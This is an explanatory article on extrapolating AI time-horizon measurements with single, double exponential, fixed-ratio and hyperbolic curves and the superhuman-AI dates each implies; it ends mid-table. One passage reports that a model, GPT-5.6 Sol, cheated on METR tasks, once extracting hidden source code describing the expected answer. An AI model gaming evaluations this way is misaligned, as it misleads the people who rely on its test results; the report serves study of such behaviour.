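# Single and double exponential extrapolation of AI capability, and the dates each implies for superhuman AI

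## What is being extrapolated, and what do single and double exponential mean?

Superhuman AI is AI that does some kind of work better than the best people. To estimate when it will arrive, forecasters often plot what AI systems could do in past years, draw a curve through the points and extend it until it reaches the level they care about. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore did the same for computer chips in the twentieth century. He saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would keep doubling. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than 50 years.

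The forecast date depends on what the forecaster plots and on the shape of the curve. A single exponential doubles at fixed intervals, while a double exponential doubles at ever shorter intervals. Both can fit much the same past data and still reach the same milestone years or decades apart.

### Why one test is not enough

AI capability has no natural unit like the number of components on a chip. For years, researchers tracked it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks on which each model gets a score. Scores only run from 0% to 100%, so a benchmark cannot separate models that would all score close to either limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at each end. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was far better.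 The much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

Between those ends, scores tend to follow an S-shaped path. Progress on any one benchmark therefore looks slow, then fast, then levels off, even if the models improve at a constant pace. Most benchmarks go through the whole cycle within years or even months. Researchers then write a harder one, but 40% on the new test and 90% on the old one can't be plotted on the same scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark designers often pick tasks because current models fail at them. This selection skews any comparison with people.

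Forecasters mostly use two measures to try to get around this. One measures difficulty by how long the work takes a human, and the other combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of the companies that build them. It measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task.

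Kwa and colleagues at METR started with 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

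They then timed people on the tasks. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean does. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, working inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

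Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the success rate falls roughly in line with the logarithm of the task's length. In other words, going from one minute to ten costs a model about as much as going from ten minutes to a hundred. So for each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

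Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time. Each model's fit estimates $h$ and a steepness $\beta$, which sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. If $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$ (with natural logarithms). In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Since both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, the 80% figure is not really an independent measurement.

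For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has an estimated 50% horizon of 214 minutes (95% confidence interval 117 to 480 minutes) on the enlarged suite of 228 tasks in METR (2026). The fitted curve gives GPT-5 a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person a little over three and a half hours. If its 80% horizon is shorter by the usual factor, GPT-5 should complete about four in five tasks that take a skilled person roughly 35 to 55 minutes. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat.

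A model with even odds of success at a given task length can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was earlier estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

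The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, according to a METR note on common misreadings. Because the unit is hours, people often mistake it for how long an AI can work unattended, but when models do solve a task they are usually much faster than people. Doing a thousand separate one-hour maths problems does not lengthen the horizon beyond one hour. The people METR timed had no prior familiarity with each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who already knows the code may need far less.

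### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from existing benchmarks. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around exams. If two pupils sit different exams, their marks alone do not show who is better, because one exam may have been harder. But if enough pupils sit overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can work out from all the marks together how able each pupil is and how hard each question is.

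Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, treat each benchmark as an exam statistician treats a single question. Each model $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the predicted score is $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$, so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. They estimate all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the actual scores, which in the 2025 paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, and a chain of these links connects models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero, while the public index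 uses a stretched version of the scale on which GPT-5 is at about 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a trend over time cannot result from assuming one.

Summarizing a model's ability in a single number is a simplification: Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on one coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Still, Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale rises linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (a linear fit accounted for 85% of the variation), and that one unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate.

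### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's measurements in round numbers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. That length rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

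On an ordinary chart with hours on the vertical axis, the first three of these would lie almost flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic chart, every doubling takes up the same height, so the distance from 30 seconds to one minute is the same as the distance from six hours to twelve.

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. Two models are enough for a crude estimate. The horizon grew from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 35 months. That is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings, so each doubling took a little under five months on average. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for all the leading models, then calculates the doubling time from the slope. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got about seven months.

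The chart assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps, but they may not be equally hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found the step from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A model series that improved at an even pace could therefore trace an uneven line on the chart.

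### Two ways to continue the line

Suppose the 50% time horizon is one hour today and the first doubling takes four months. On a single exponential, every later doubling also takes four months. On the double exponential in the table below, the rate of doubling grows by half each year. The figures are illustrative and not fitted to any data.

| Time horizon reaches | Single exponential | Double exponential |
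|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | month 4 | month 4 |
| 4 hours | month 8 | month 7.5 |
| 8 hours | month 12 | month 10.7 |
| 16 hours | month 16 | month 13.5 |
| 32 hours | month 20 | month 16.1 |
| 64 hours | month 24 | month 18.5 |

In the right-hand column, the gap between doublings shrinks from 4 months to about 2.4. This makes little difference for most of the first year. The two curves reach eight hours within six weeks of each other, too close to tell apart with an error bar like the one on GPT-5, which is roughly a factor of two each way. By the end of the third year, the single exponential reaches 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, while the double exponential has passed 87,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work.

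On a logarithmic chart, a single exponential is a straight line. A double exponential curves upward because the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially, hence the name. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of METR's horizons and tests a straight line, an exponential and several other shapes against them. The ECI needs no such conversion because it already behaves like a logarithm of the horizon.

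Double exponential growth is one kind of superexponential growth, which means any growth whose doubling time shrinks. Some forecasts instead use a fixed-ratio curve, on which each doubling takes a set fraction, say 90%, of the time the last one took, and others use hyperbolic growth. Both of those curves go to infinity at a finite date, whereas a double exponential has a finite value on every date.

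Forecasters who look at the same chart disagree mainly about whether the line is straight or bends upward. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours in January 2026. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and raised her median guess to 24 hours. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

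A single estimate of 12 hours does not prove that progress is accelerating, though. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a more than tenfold jump. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more at that point, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

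Newer evidence has not settled whether the trend is a single or a double exponential. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements, which used a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, while models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment. Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on progress inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Steady doubling would give a straight line on this scale, so the faster rise is an upward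 bend. But a double exponential has to keep bending, and a line that bends once and then runs straight at a steeper angle is still a single exponential with a shorter doubling time. Outsiders also cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

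Forecast dates can depend heavily on how far the time-horizon curve bends. In its note on misreadings, METR uses the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as an example. METR says that changing the single parameter that controls the bend can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The automated coder, one of the model's milestones, is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

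## How do the curves differ mathematically?

Double exponential, fixed-ratio and hyperbolic curves are all superexponential, but only the last two become infinite on a definite date, because their doubling times shrink faster.

The easiest way to compare the curves is to count doublings. A horizon that starts at $H_0$ and doubles $n$ times reaches

$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^n$$

Ten doublings from one hour give 1,024 hours, about half a working year of 2,000 hours. Twenty give roughly 500 working years, and forty give about 550 million. Each curve below determines how long $n$ doublings take when the doubling time starts at $T$.

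### Single exponential

Every doubling takes $T$, so

$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = Tn, \qquad H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

On this curve, the horizon grows without limit but is finite on every date. If today's true horizon is half the measured one, every later milestone arrives one doubling time late. With a doubling time $T$ of 4 months, a tenfold overestimate delays each milestone by only about 13 months, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

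### Double exponential

On the double exponential curve, the number of doublings per month grows exponentially, from $1/T$ at the start to $e^{ct}/T$ after $t$ months, where $T$ is the initial doubling time in months and $c$ is the growth rate. The doubling time is the inverse, $Te^{-ct}$, so it halves every $\ln 2 / c$ months.

Adding up the rate from the start until time $t$ gives the number of doublings so far:

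$$n = \int_0^t \frac{e^{cs}}{T}\,ds = \frac{e^{ct} - 1}{cT}$$

Solving for $t$ gives the time that $n$ doublings take:

$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = \frac{\ln(1 + cTn)}{c}$$

The horizon is $H_0 \cdot 2^{(e^{ct}-1)/(cT)}$, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. It is finite at every finite $t$ because $e^{ct}$ is finite.

$T$ is the doubling time at the starting instant. The rate begins to rise straight away, so the first full doubling takes slightly less than $T$. (In the earlier table the first doubling took exactly four months, which corresponds to a $T$ of about 4.3.)

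Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as

$$\log(\text{horizon}) = a + b\,e^{c(\text{date} + d)}$$

and point out that it contains the single exponential as a limiting case. When $x$ is small, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$, so if $c$ is small the logarithm of the horizon rises in what is nearly a straight line. The formula for the time behaves the same way: as $c$ approaches zero, $\ln(1 + cTn)/c$ approaches $Tn$. With its extra parameter free, a double exponential can therefore match any set of measurements at least as closely as a single exponential can. A slightly closer match is weak evidence that $c$ is really above zero.

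### The fixed-ratio curve in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind it, defines superexponential growth as growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is a fixed-ratio curve with a ratio $q$ of 0.9. It is not a double exponential, although people often use that term for any line that bends upward on a logarithmic chart.

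The first doubling takes $T$, the second $Tq$, the third $Tq^2$, and so on. The total time for $n$ doublings is a geometric series:

$$S = T + Tq + Tq^2 + \dots + Tq^{n-1}$$

Multiplying every term by $q$ gives

$$qS = Tq + Tq^2 + \dots + Tq^{n}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first term of one and the last term of the other, leaving $S - qS = T - Tq^n$. Dividing by $1 - q$ gives

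$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = \frac{T(1 - q^n)}{1 - q}$$

If $q$ is below 1, $q^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total never exceeds

$$t^* = \frac{T}{1 - q}$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into the time before $t^*$, so $t^*$ is the date of the finite-time singularity. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, this time is ten times the first doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months, which puts the singularity 45 months after the start, before they allow for any speed-up from AI that does AI research.

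The same formula gives the horizon at any date. Rearranged, it reads $q^n = 1 - t/t^*$, and solving for $n$ and putting the result into $H_0 \cdot 2^n$ gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

This is a power law in the time left before the singularity. For a ratio of 0.9, $k$ is about 6.6, so each time the remaining time halves, the horizon grows by a factor of about 96. The remaining time can halve any number of times before $t^*$, so the horizon grows without limit as $t^*$ approaches. At $t^*$ the bracket is zero and the formula divides by zero, and after $t^*$ it gives no meaningful value.

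Doublings get shorter on both curves, but only the fixed-ratio curve reaches infinity at a finite date, because its doublings shorten faster. Their lengths fall geometrically, so even infinitely many of them have a finite sum. On a double exponential, the $n$th doubling takes roughly $1/(cn)$ once $n$ is large, so the lengths fall in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, although very slowly.

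An infinite 80% horizon would mean that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, as measured by how long they take a human. Lifland and Jurkovic say it isn't clear that AI will ever reach one, since success rates could keep falling as tasks get longer. A forecast only needs to extend the curve to the horizon that the forecaster thinks is enough for superhuman work.

### Where the singularity falls

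The formula for $t^*$ contains the first doubling time and the ratio, but not the starting horizon. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to this. If today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and the doubling time stayed the same, the curve would still become infinite on the same day.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. A curve that starts lower should then reach a 15-minute horizon later, and from there double at the pace the original curve had at 15 minutes. In the response's example, the doubling time is 5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and the new starting point is one millisecond, about 20 doublings lower. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doubling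 time at one millisecond has to be about 40 months, and the singularity is then 33 years away instead of four.

I think this answers the objection as a matter of logic, but it makes the curve depend on a stronger assumption. The forecaster has to believe that a given horizon corresponds to a particular doubling time, and has to know the current doubling time accurately. With a ratio of 0.9, a one-month error in $T$ moves the singularity by ten months.

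The ratio matters even more. With $T$ at 4 months, the singularity comes after 27 months if the ratio is 0.85, after 40 months if it is 0.9, after 80 months if it is 0.95, and after more than 33 years if it is 0.99. The ratio affects the early part of the curve far less. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.92 delays the tenth doubling by about two months and the singularity by ten.

The *Response* applies the ratio to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If the first doubling of the horizon takes $\tau$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, the second takes $d\tau$, the third $d^2\tau$, and so on. The doubling difficulty factor $d$ corresponds to $q$, and the forecasters' median estimate for it is 0.92. Infinitely many doublings then take $\tau/(1-d)$ orders of magnitude, or $12.5\tau$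 when $d = 0.92$.

If effective compute grows by the same factor every month, this is the fixed-ratio curve from before, with $q$ equal to $d$. The singularity comes later if that growth slows and sooner if it speeds up. For this reason, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats the shape of horizon growth separately from any acceleration from AI that does research, and lets users choose an exponential or subexponential shape instead. Lifland and Jurkovic's "exponential" label can mislead, because that option has a constant doubling time only before they add the research speed-up. Afterwards, its doubling time in calendar months shrinks too.

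### Hyperbolic growth

In the simplest hyperbolic curve, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. The horizon doubles each time the remaining time halves, so this is the fixed-ratio curve with a ratio of one half, and the singularity comes after $2T$.

Epoch AI uses a steeper version, in which the logarithm of the horizon is hyperbolic:

$$\log H = a + \frac{b}{t_0 - t}$$

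Here $t_0$ is the date of the singularity, measured from the start. Choosing $b$ so that the doubling time starts at $T$ gives

$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = \frac{Tn\,t_0}{t_0 + Tn}$$

For small $n$ this is close to $Tn$, as on a single exponential. As $n$ grows it approaches $t_0$ without ever passing it.

Close to the singularity, Epoch's curve rises faster than the fixed-ratio curve. On the fixed-ratio curve, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity, so each halving of that time adds the same number of doublings (6.6 at a ratio of 0.9). On Epoch's curve, the doubling time is proportional to the square of the time left, so near the end each halving of that time roughly doubles the total number of doublings.

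### Gentler bends and slower growth

A curve can also bend upward less sharply than a double exponential. The simplest case is a quadratic in the logarithm, $\log H = a + bt + ct^2$ with $c$ above zero, on which the doubling rate rises by a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed percentage. If the rate rises by $g$ doublings per month each month,

$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = \frac{\sqrt{1 + 2gT^2n} - 1}{gT}$$

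For large $n$, the time on the quadratic grows with the square root of $n$, whereas the time on a double exponential grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The quadratic has a finite value on every date.

Epoch AI includes two other curves that stay finite. One is $\log H = a + t(b + c\ln t)$, which accelerates even more gently than the quadratic. The other is a power law, $\log H = a + b(t + t_0)^p$ with $p$ above 1, where $t_0$ is a shift in time and not a singularity. The fixed-ratio curve is also a power law, but it reaches infinity at a finite date. It raises the time remaining before that date to a negative power to get the horizon itself, whereas Epoch's power law raises elapsed time to a positive power to get the logarithm of the horizon.

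Growth is subexponential if each doubling takes longer than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic model this with the same fixed-ratio rule but a ratio of 1.1, so that every doubling takes 10% more time. The sum is the same as before, with the signs turned round because $q$ is now above 1:

$$\text{time for } n \text{ doublings} = \frac{T(q^n - 1)}{q - 1}$$

With $T$ at 4 months, ten doublings take 64 months and twenty take 19 years. The horizon still eventually passes any given length, but in the long run it grows roughly as the seventh power of elapsed time, which is slower than any exponential.

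A logistic curve has a ceiling, but Kwa and colleagues note that its early part is almost indistinguishable from a single exponential. They consider it essentially impossible to predict a plateau before the measurements show any sign of levelling off. Steady doubling so far is therefore compatible with growth that later stops or speeds up.

### The same first ten doublings

Suppose the doubling time starts at 4 months. The table gives the number of months taken by four illustrative curves, which are not fitted to data: a single exponential, a fixed-ratio curve with a ratio of 0.9, a double exponential whose doubling time halves every 24 months, and an Epoch-style hyperbolic curve with a singularity at 75 months.

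| Doublings | Single exponential | Double exponential | Fixed-ratio | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 26.6 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 41.4 | 35.1 | 38.7 |
| 40 | 160 | 59.8 | 39.4 | 51.1 |
| 80 | 320 | 80.6 | 39.99 | 60.8 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 40 | 75 |

Over the first ten doublings, the double exponential and the fixed-ratio curve reach any given horizon within about 18 days of each other. On any date in the first 26 months, their horizons differ by at most about a fifth. Measurements as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 could not distinguish the two curves.

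The double exponential reaches its twentieth doubling six months after the fixed-ratio curve does, and its fortieth 20 months after. The fortieth doubling takes about three weeks on the double exponential and two days on the fixed-ratio curve. In month 39, the fixed-ratio horizon is more than 100,000 times as long as the double exponential's. A month later, the fixed-ratio horizon is infinite, while the double exponential still takes over a month per doubling.

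The hyperbolic curve agrees with the fixed-ratio curve and the double exponential for the first ten doublings, then runs between them for a while. It is slower than the fixed-ratio curve throughout the later rows of the table, but it also has a singularity, so it overtakes the double exponential and stays ahead. A quadratic that reaches ten doublings at the same time as the double exponential would take about 69 months to reach forty.

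The record from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 contains only about ten and a half doublings of the horizon, and curves that agree over a range of that size can still differ on whether the horizon ever becomes infinite. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, includes an attempt to fit a curve with a finite-time singularity. The Bayesian method it used starts from a prior guess about the singularity date and revises it using the data. The revised estimate was almost the same as the prior guess, so the data contained almost no information about when the singularity would occur on such a curve.

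## When does each curve reach a superhuman level?

A trend line gives a date only once the forecaster has picked a threshold, the time horizon at which AI would count as superhuman. The thresholds in use range from one month to ten years of human work, at 40 hours a week.

### How long a horizon is enough?

Kwa and colleagues chose one work-month, or 167 hours, for two reasons. AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task must also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees start to finish onboarding and become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that their trend predicts Ngo's kind of AI, because they only test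 models on software and research tasks.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will use AI to write software they now buy, goes up to one work-year, or 2,000 hours.

Lifland and Jurkovic instead started from a definition of superhuman AI and asked what horizon it would need. Their superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and 5% of the company's computing budget is enough to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers. It doesn't have to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

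The two forecasters disagreed about the 80% horizon such a system would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months (240 hours), with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. Lifland estimated 10 years (20,000 hours), with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Their central estimates are more than six doublings apart.

Lifland first estimated how long a real-world task an AI would need to handle, measured by the time the best people take when they have strong incentives. He thought six months would be enough, because an AI that fairly consistently completes six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure twentyfold for METR's tasks, for two reasons. Real projects have difficulties that METR's tasks leave out, above all poor feedback on whether the work is going well. The people METR timed were also slower than the best engineers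 and new to the code, which makes the tasks look longer. He acknowledged that some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict, which is a reason to raise the figure by less.

Jurkovic pointed out that people, like AI, fail more often on longer tasks. The people METR timed on its tasks have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its own horizon is that long. Jurkovic considered 10 years a sensible upper bound and thought a one-month horizon would probably let AI automate large parts of AI research with a little human help.

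### Why a long horizon may not be superhuman

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and METR staff took to fix issues in software that the staff maintained. The contractors, who were new to the code like the people METR timed for its tasks, took 5 to 18 times as long. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict, but was worse than expected from the maintainers' times. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 167 hours would take a maintainer about 9 to 33 hours. Lifland notes that the gap may be smaller on long tasks, because a newcomer then has time to learn the code.

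A 50% success rate is also too low for some work, which is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to METR's note on misreadings. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

Horizons also differ by kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. An AI could therefore pass any of these thresholds in programming and still be far below human level at other work.

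METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer scores them. Performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, according to METR's results page. In METR's November 2026 tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Most human projects that last months also involve other people. METR says it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

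OpenAI's agents succeed less often at the company's own research work than one would expect from METR's horizons. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, months after METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Their success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

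Naam responds to such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can do. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. OpenAI warns that its figures are not a clean measure of the trend, because its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

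Part of the difference in level may come from whose time is measured. If a maintainer who knows the code works 5 to 18 times faster than a contractor, a task that takes the contractor 12 hours takes the maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. An hour on METR's scale then represents much less work than an hour of an experienced researcher's time. This supports setting the threshold well above the length of the real projects the AI has to complete, as Lifland's twentyfold adjustment does.

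### Published straight-line dates

Kwa and colleagues extended their straight line to 167 hours and got a central date of mid-2029. To see how much noise could move the date, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, for example by resampling the tasks, runs or models, or by multiplying the task lengths by random errors. They give the resulting range as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion.

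Neither range accounts for changes in the trend or the chance that results on these tasks don't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two factors account for most of their uncertainty. If progress followed only the 2024–2025 trend, they would expect the one-month horizon much sooner, possibly in 2027 or even late 2026. They have little confidence in this faster trend because it is based on only seven models.

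With the additional models available by October 2026, Malo and colleagues fitted one line to leading models since 2023 and another to models since 2019. The 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days on the first line and more slowly on the second. It reaches a work-week around December 2026 and a work-month around September 2027 on the faster line, compared with November 2027 and November 2028 on the slower one.

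Requiring 80% success moves the date when the horizon reaches a work-month to September 2028 on the faster line and August 2030 on the slower one. The 80% horizon then reaches a work-year in January 2030 on the faster line and August 2032 on the slower one.

Malo and colleagues also resampled the models 10,000 times. On the faster line, 90% of the dates for the work-month at 50% success fell between April 2027 and February 2028. This interval accounts for which models happen to be in the data, but not for uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

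They then tested such a line on recent models by fitting it to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and comparing it with the eight leading models released later. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. The straight line therefore rose too slowly, though a single change to a steeper one would be enough to explain the gap.

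### Dates from the same starting point

The table below shows when four curves would reach each threshold if they all start from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, 2,000 hours is 7.4 and 20,000 hours is 10.7. The dates illustrate how the curves behave and are not forecasts.

| Curve | 167 hours (one month) | 2,000 hours (one year) | 20,000 hours (ten years) |
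|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential, doubling every 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) | 43 months (September 2029) |
| Single exponential, doubling every 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) | 75 months (May 2032) |
| Double exponential, doubling time starts at 4 months and halves every 24 months | 13 months (March 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) | 28 months (June 2028) |
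| Fixed-ratio curve, first doubling takes 4 months, ratio 0.9 | 13 months (March 2027) | 22 months (December 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |

METR has measured a longer horizon since February, but starting from it would barely change the table. The largest estimate that Malo and colleagues list is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. A four-month doubling time would give almost exactly that horizon two months after Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers its measurements on that suite unreliable above 16 hours.

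OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would make a worse starting point because its horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores cheating attempts. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The shape of the curve has little effect on when it reaches the one-month threshold. The two bending curves, which start with a doubling time of four months, reach it only two or three months before the single exponential with the same initial doubling time. Choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the date by almost a year.

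The shape of the curve matters much more when the threshold is a ten-year horizon (20,000 hours). The bending curves reach it about 15 months before the four-month single exponential and about four years before the seven-month one. On a single exponential, every doubling of the threshold takes a full doubling time, so going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours adds 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 if it doubles every seven. On the bending curves, the same step adds only five to seven months, because the doublings have become much shorter by then.

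The curves' dates are further apart at the top of Lifland's interval, 1,200 years (2.4 million hours), which is 120 times his central estimate. The four-month single exponential reaches it in December 2031, more than two years after it reaches 20,000 hours. The double exponential reaches it in April 2029 and the fixed-ratio curve in December 2028. The fixed-ratio curve passes every higher threshold by June 2029, the date of its singularity.

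### Requiring 80% success

Lifland and Jurkovic set their thresholds for a superhuman coder on the 80% horizon, so dates based on the 50% horizon are too early by their definition. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings, and that both doubled at about the same pace (every 207 days at 50% and every 204 at 80%). On a single exponential, requiring 80% success therefore delays every date by 8 to 10 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by 14 to 18 months if it doubles every seven.

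The dates Malo and colleagues published are somewhat further apart, with a gap of 12 months on their faster line and 21 months on their slower one. They fitted separate lines to the 50% and 80% horizons, so the gap between those lines can change.

If Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was 2.4 hours. From there, the same four curves reach the two forecasters' central thresholds on these dates:

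| Curve | 240 hours at 80% success (Jurkovic's threshold) | 20,000 hours at 80% success (Lifland's threshold) |
|---|---|---|
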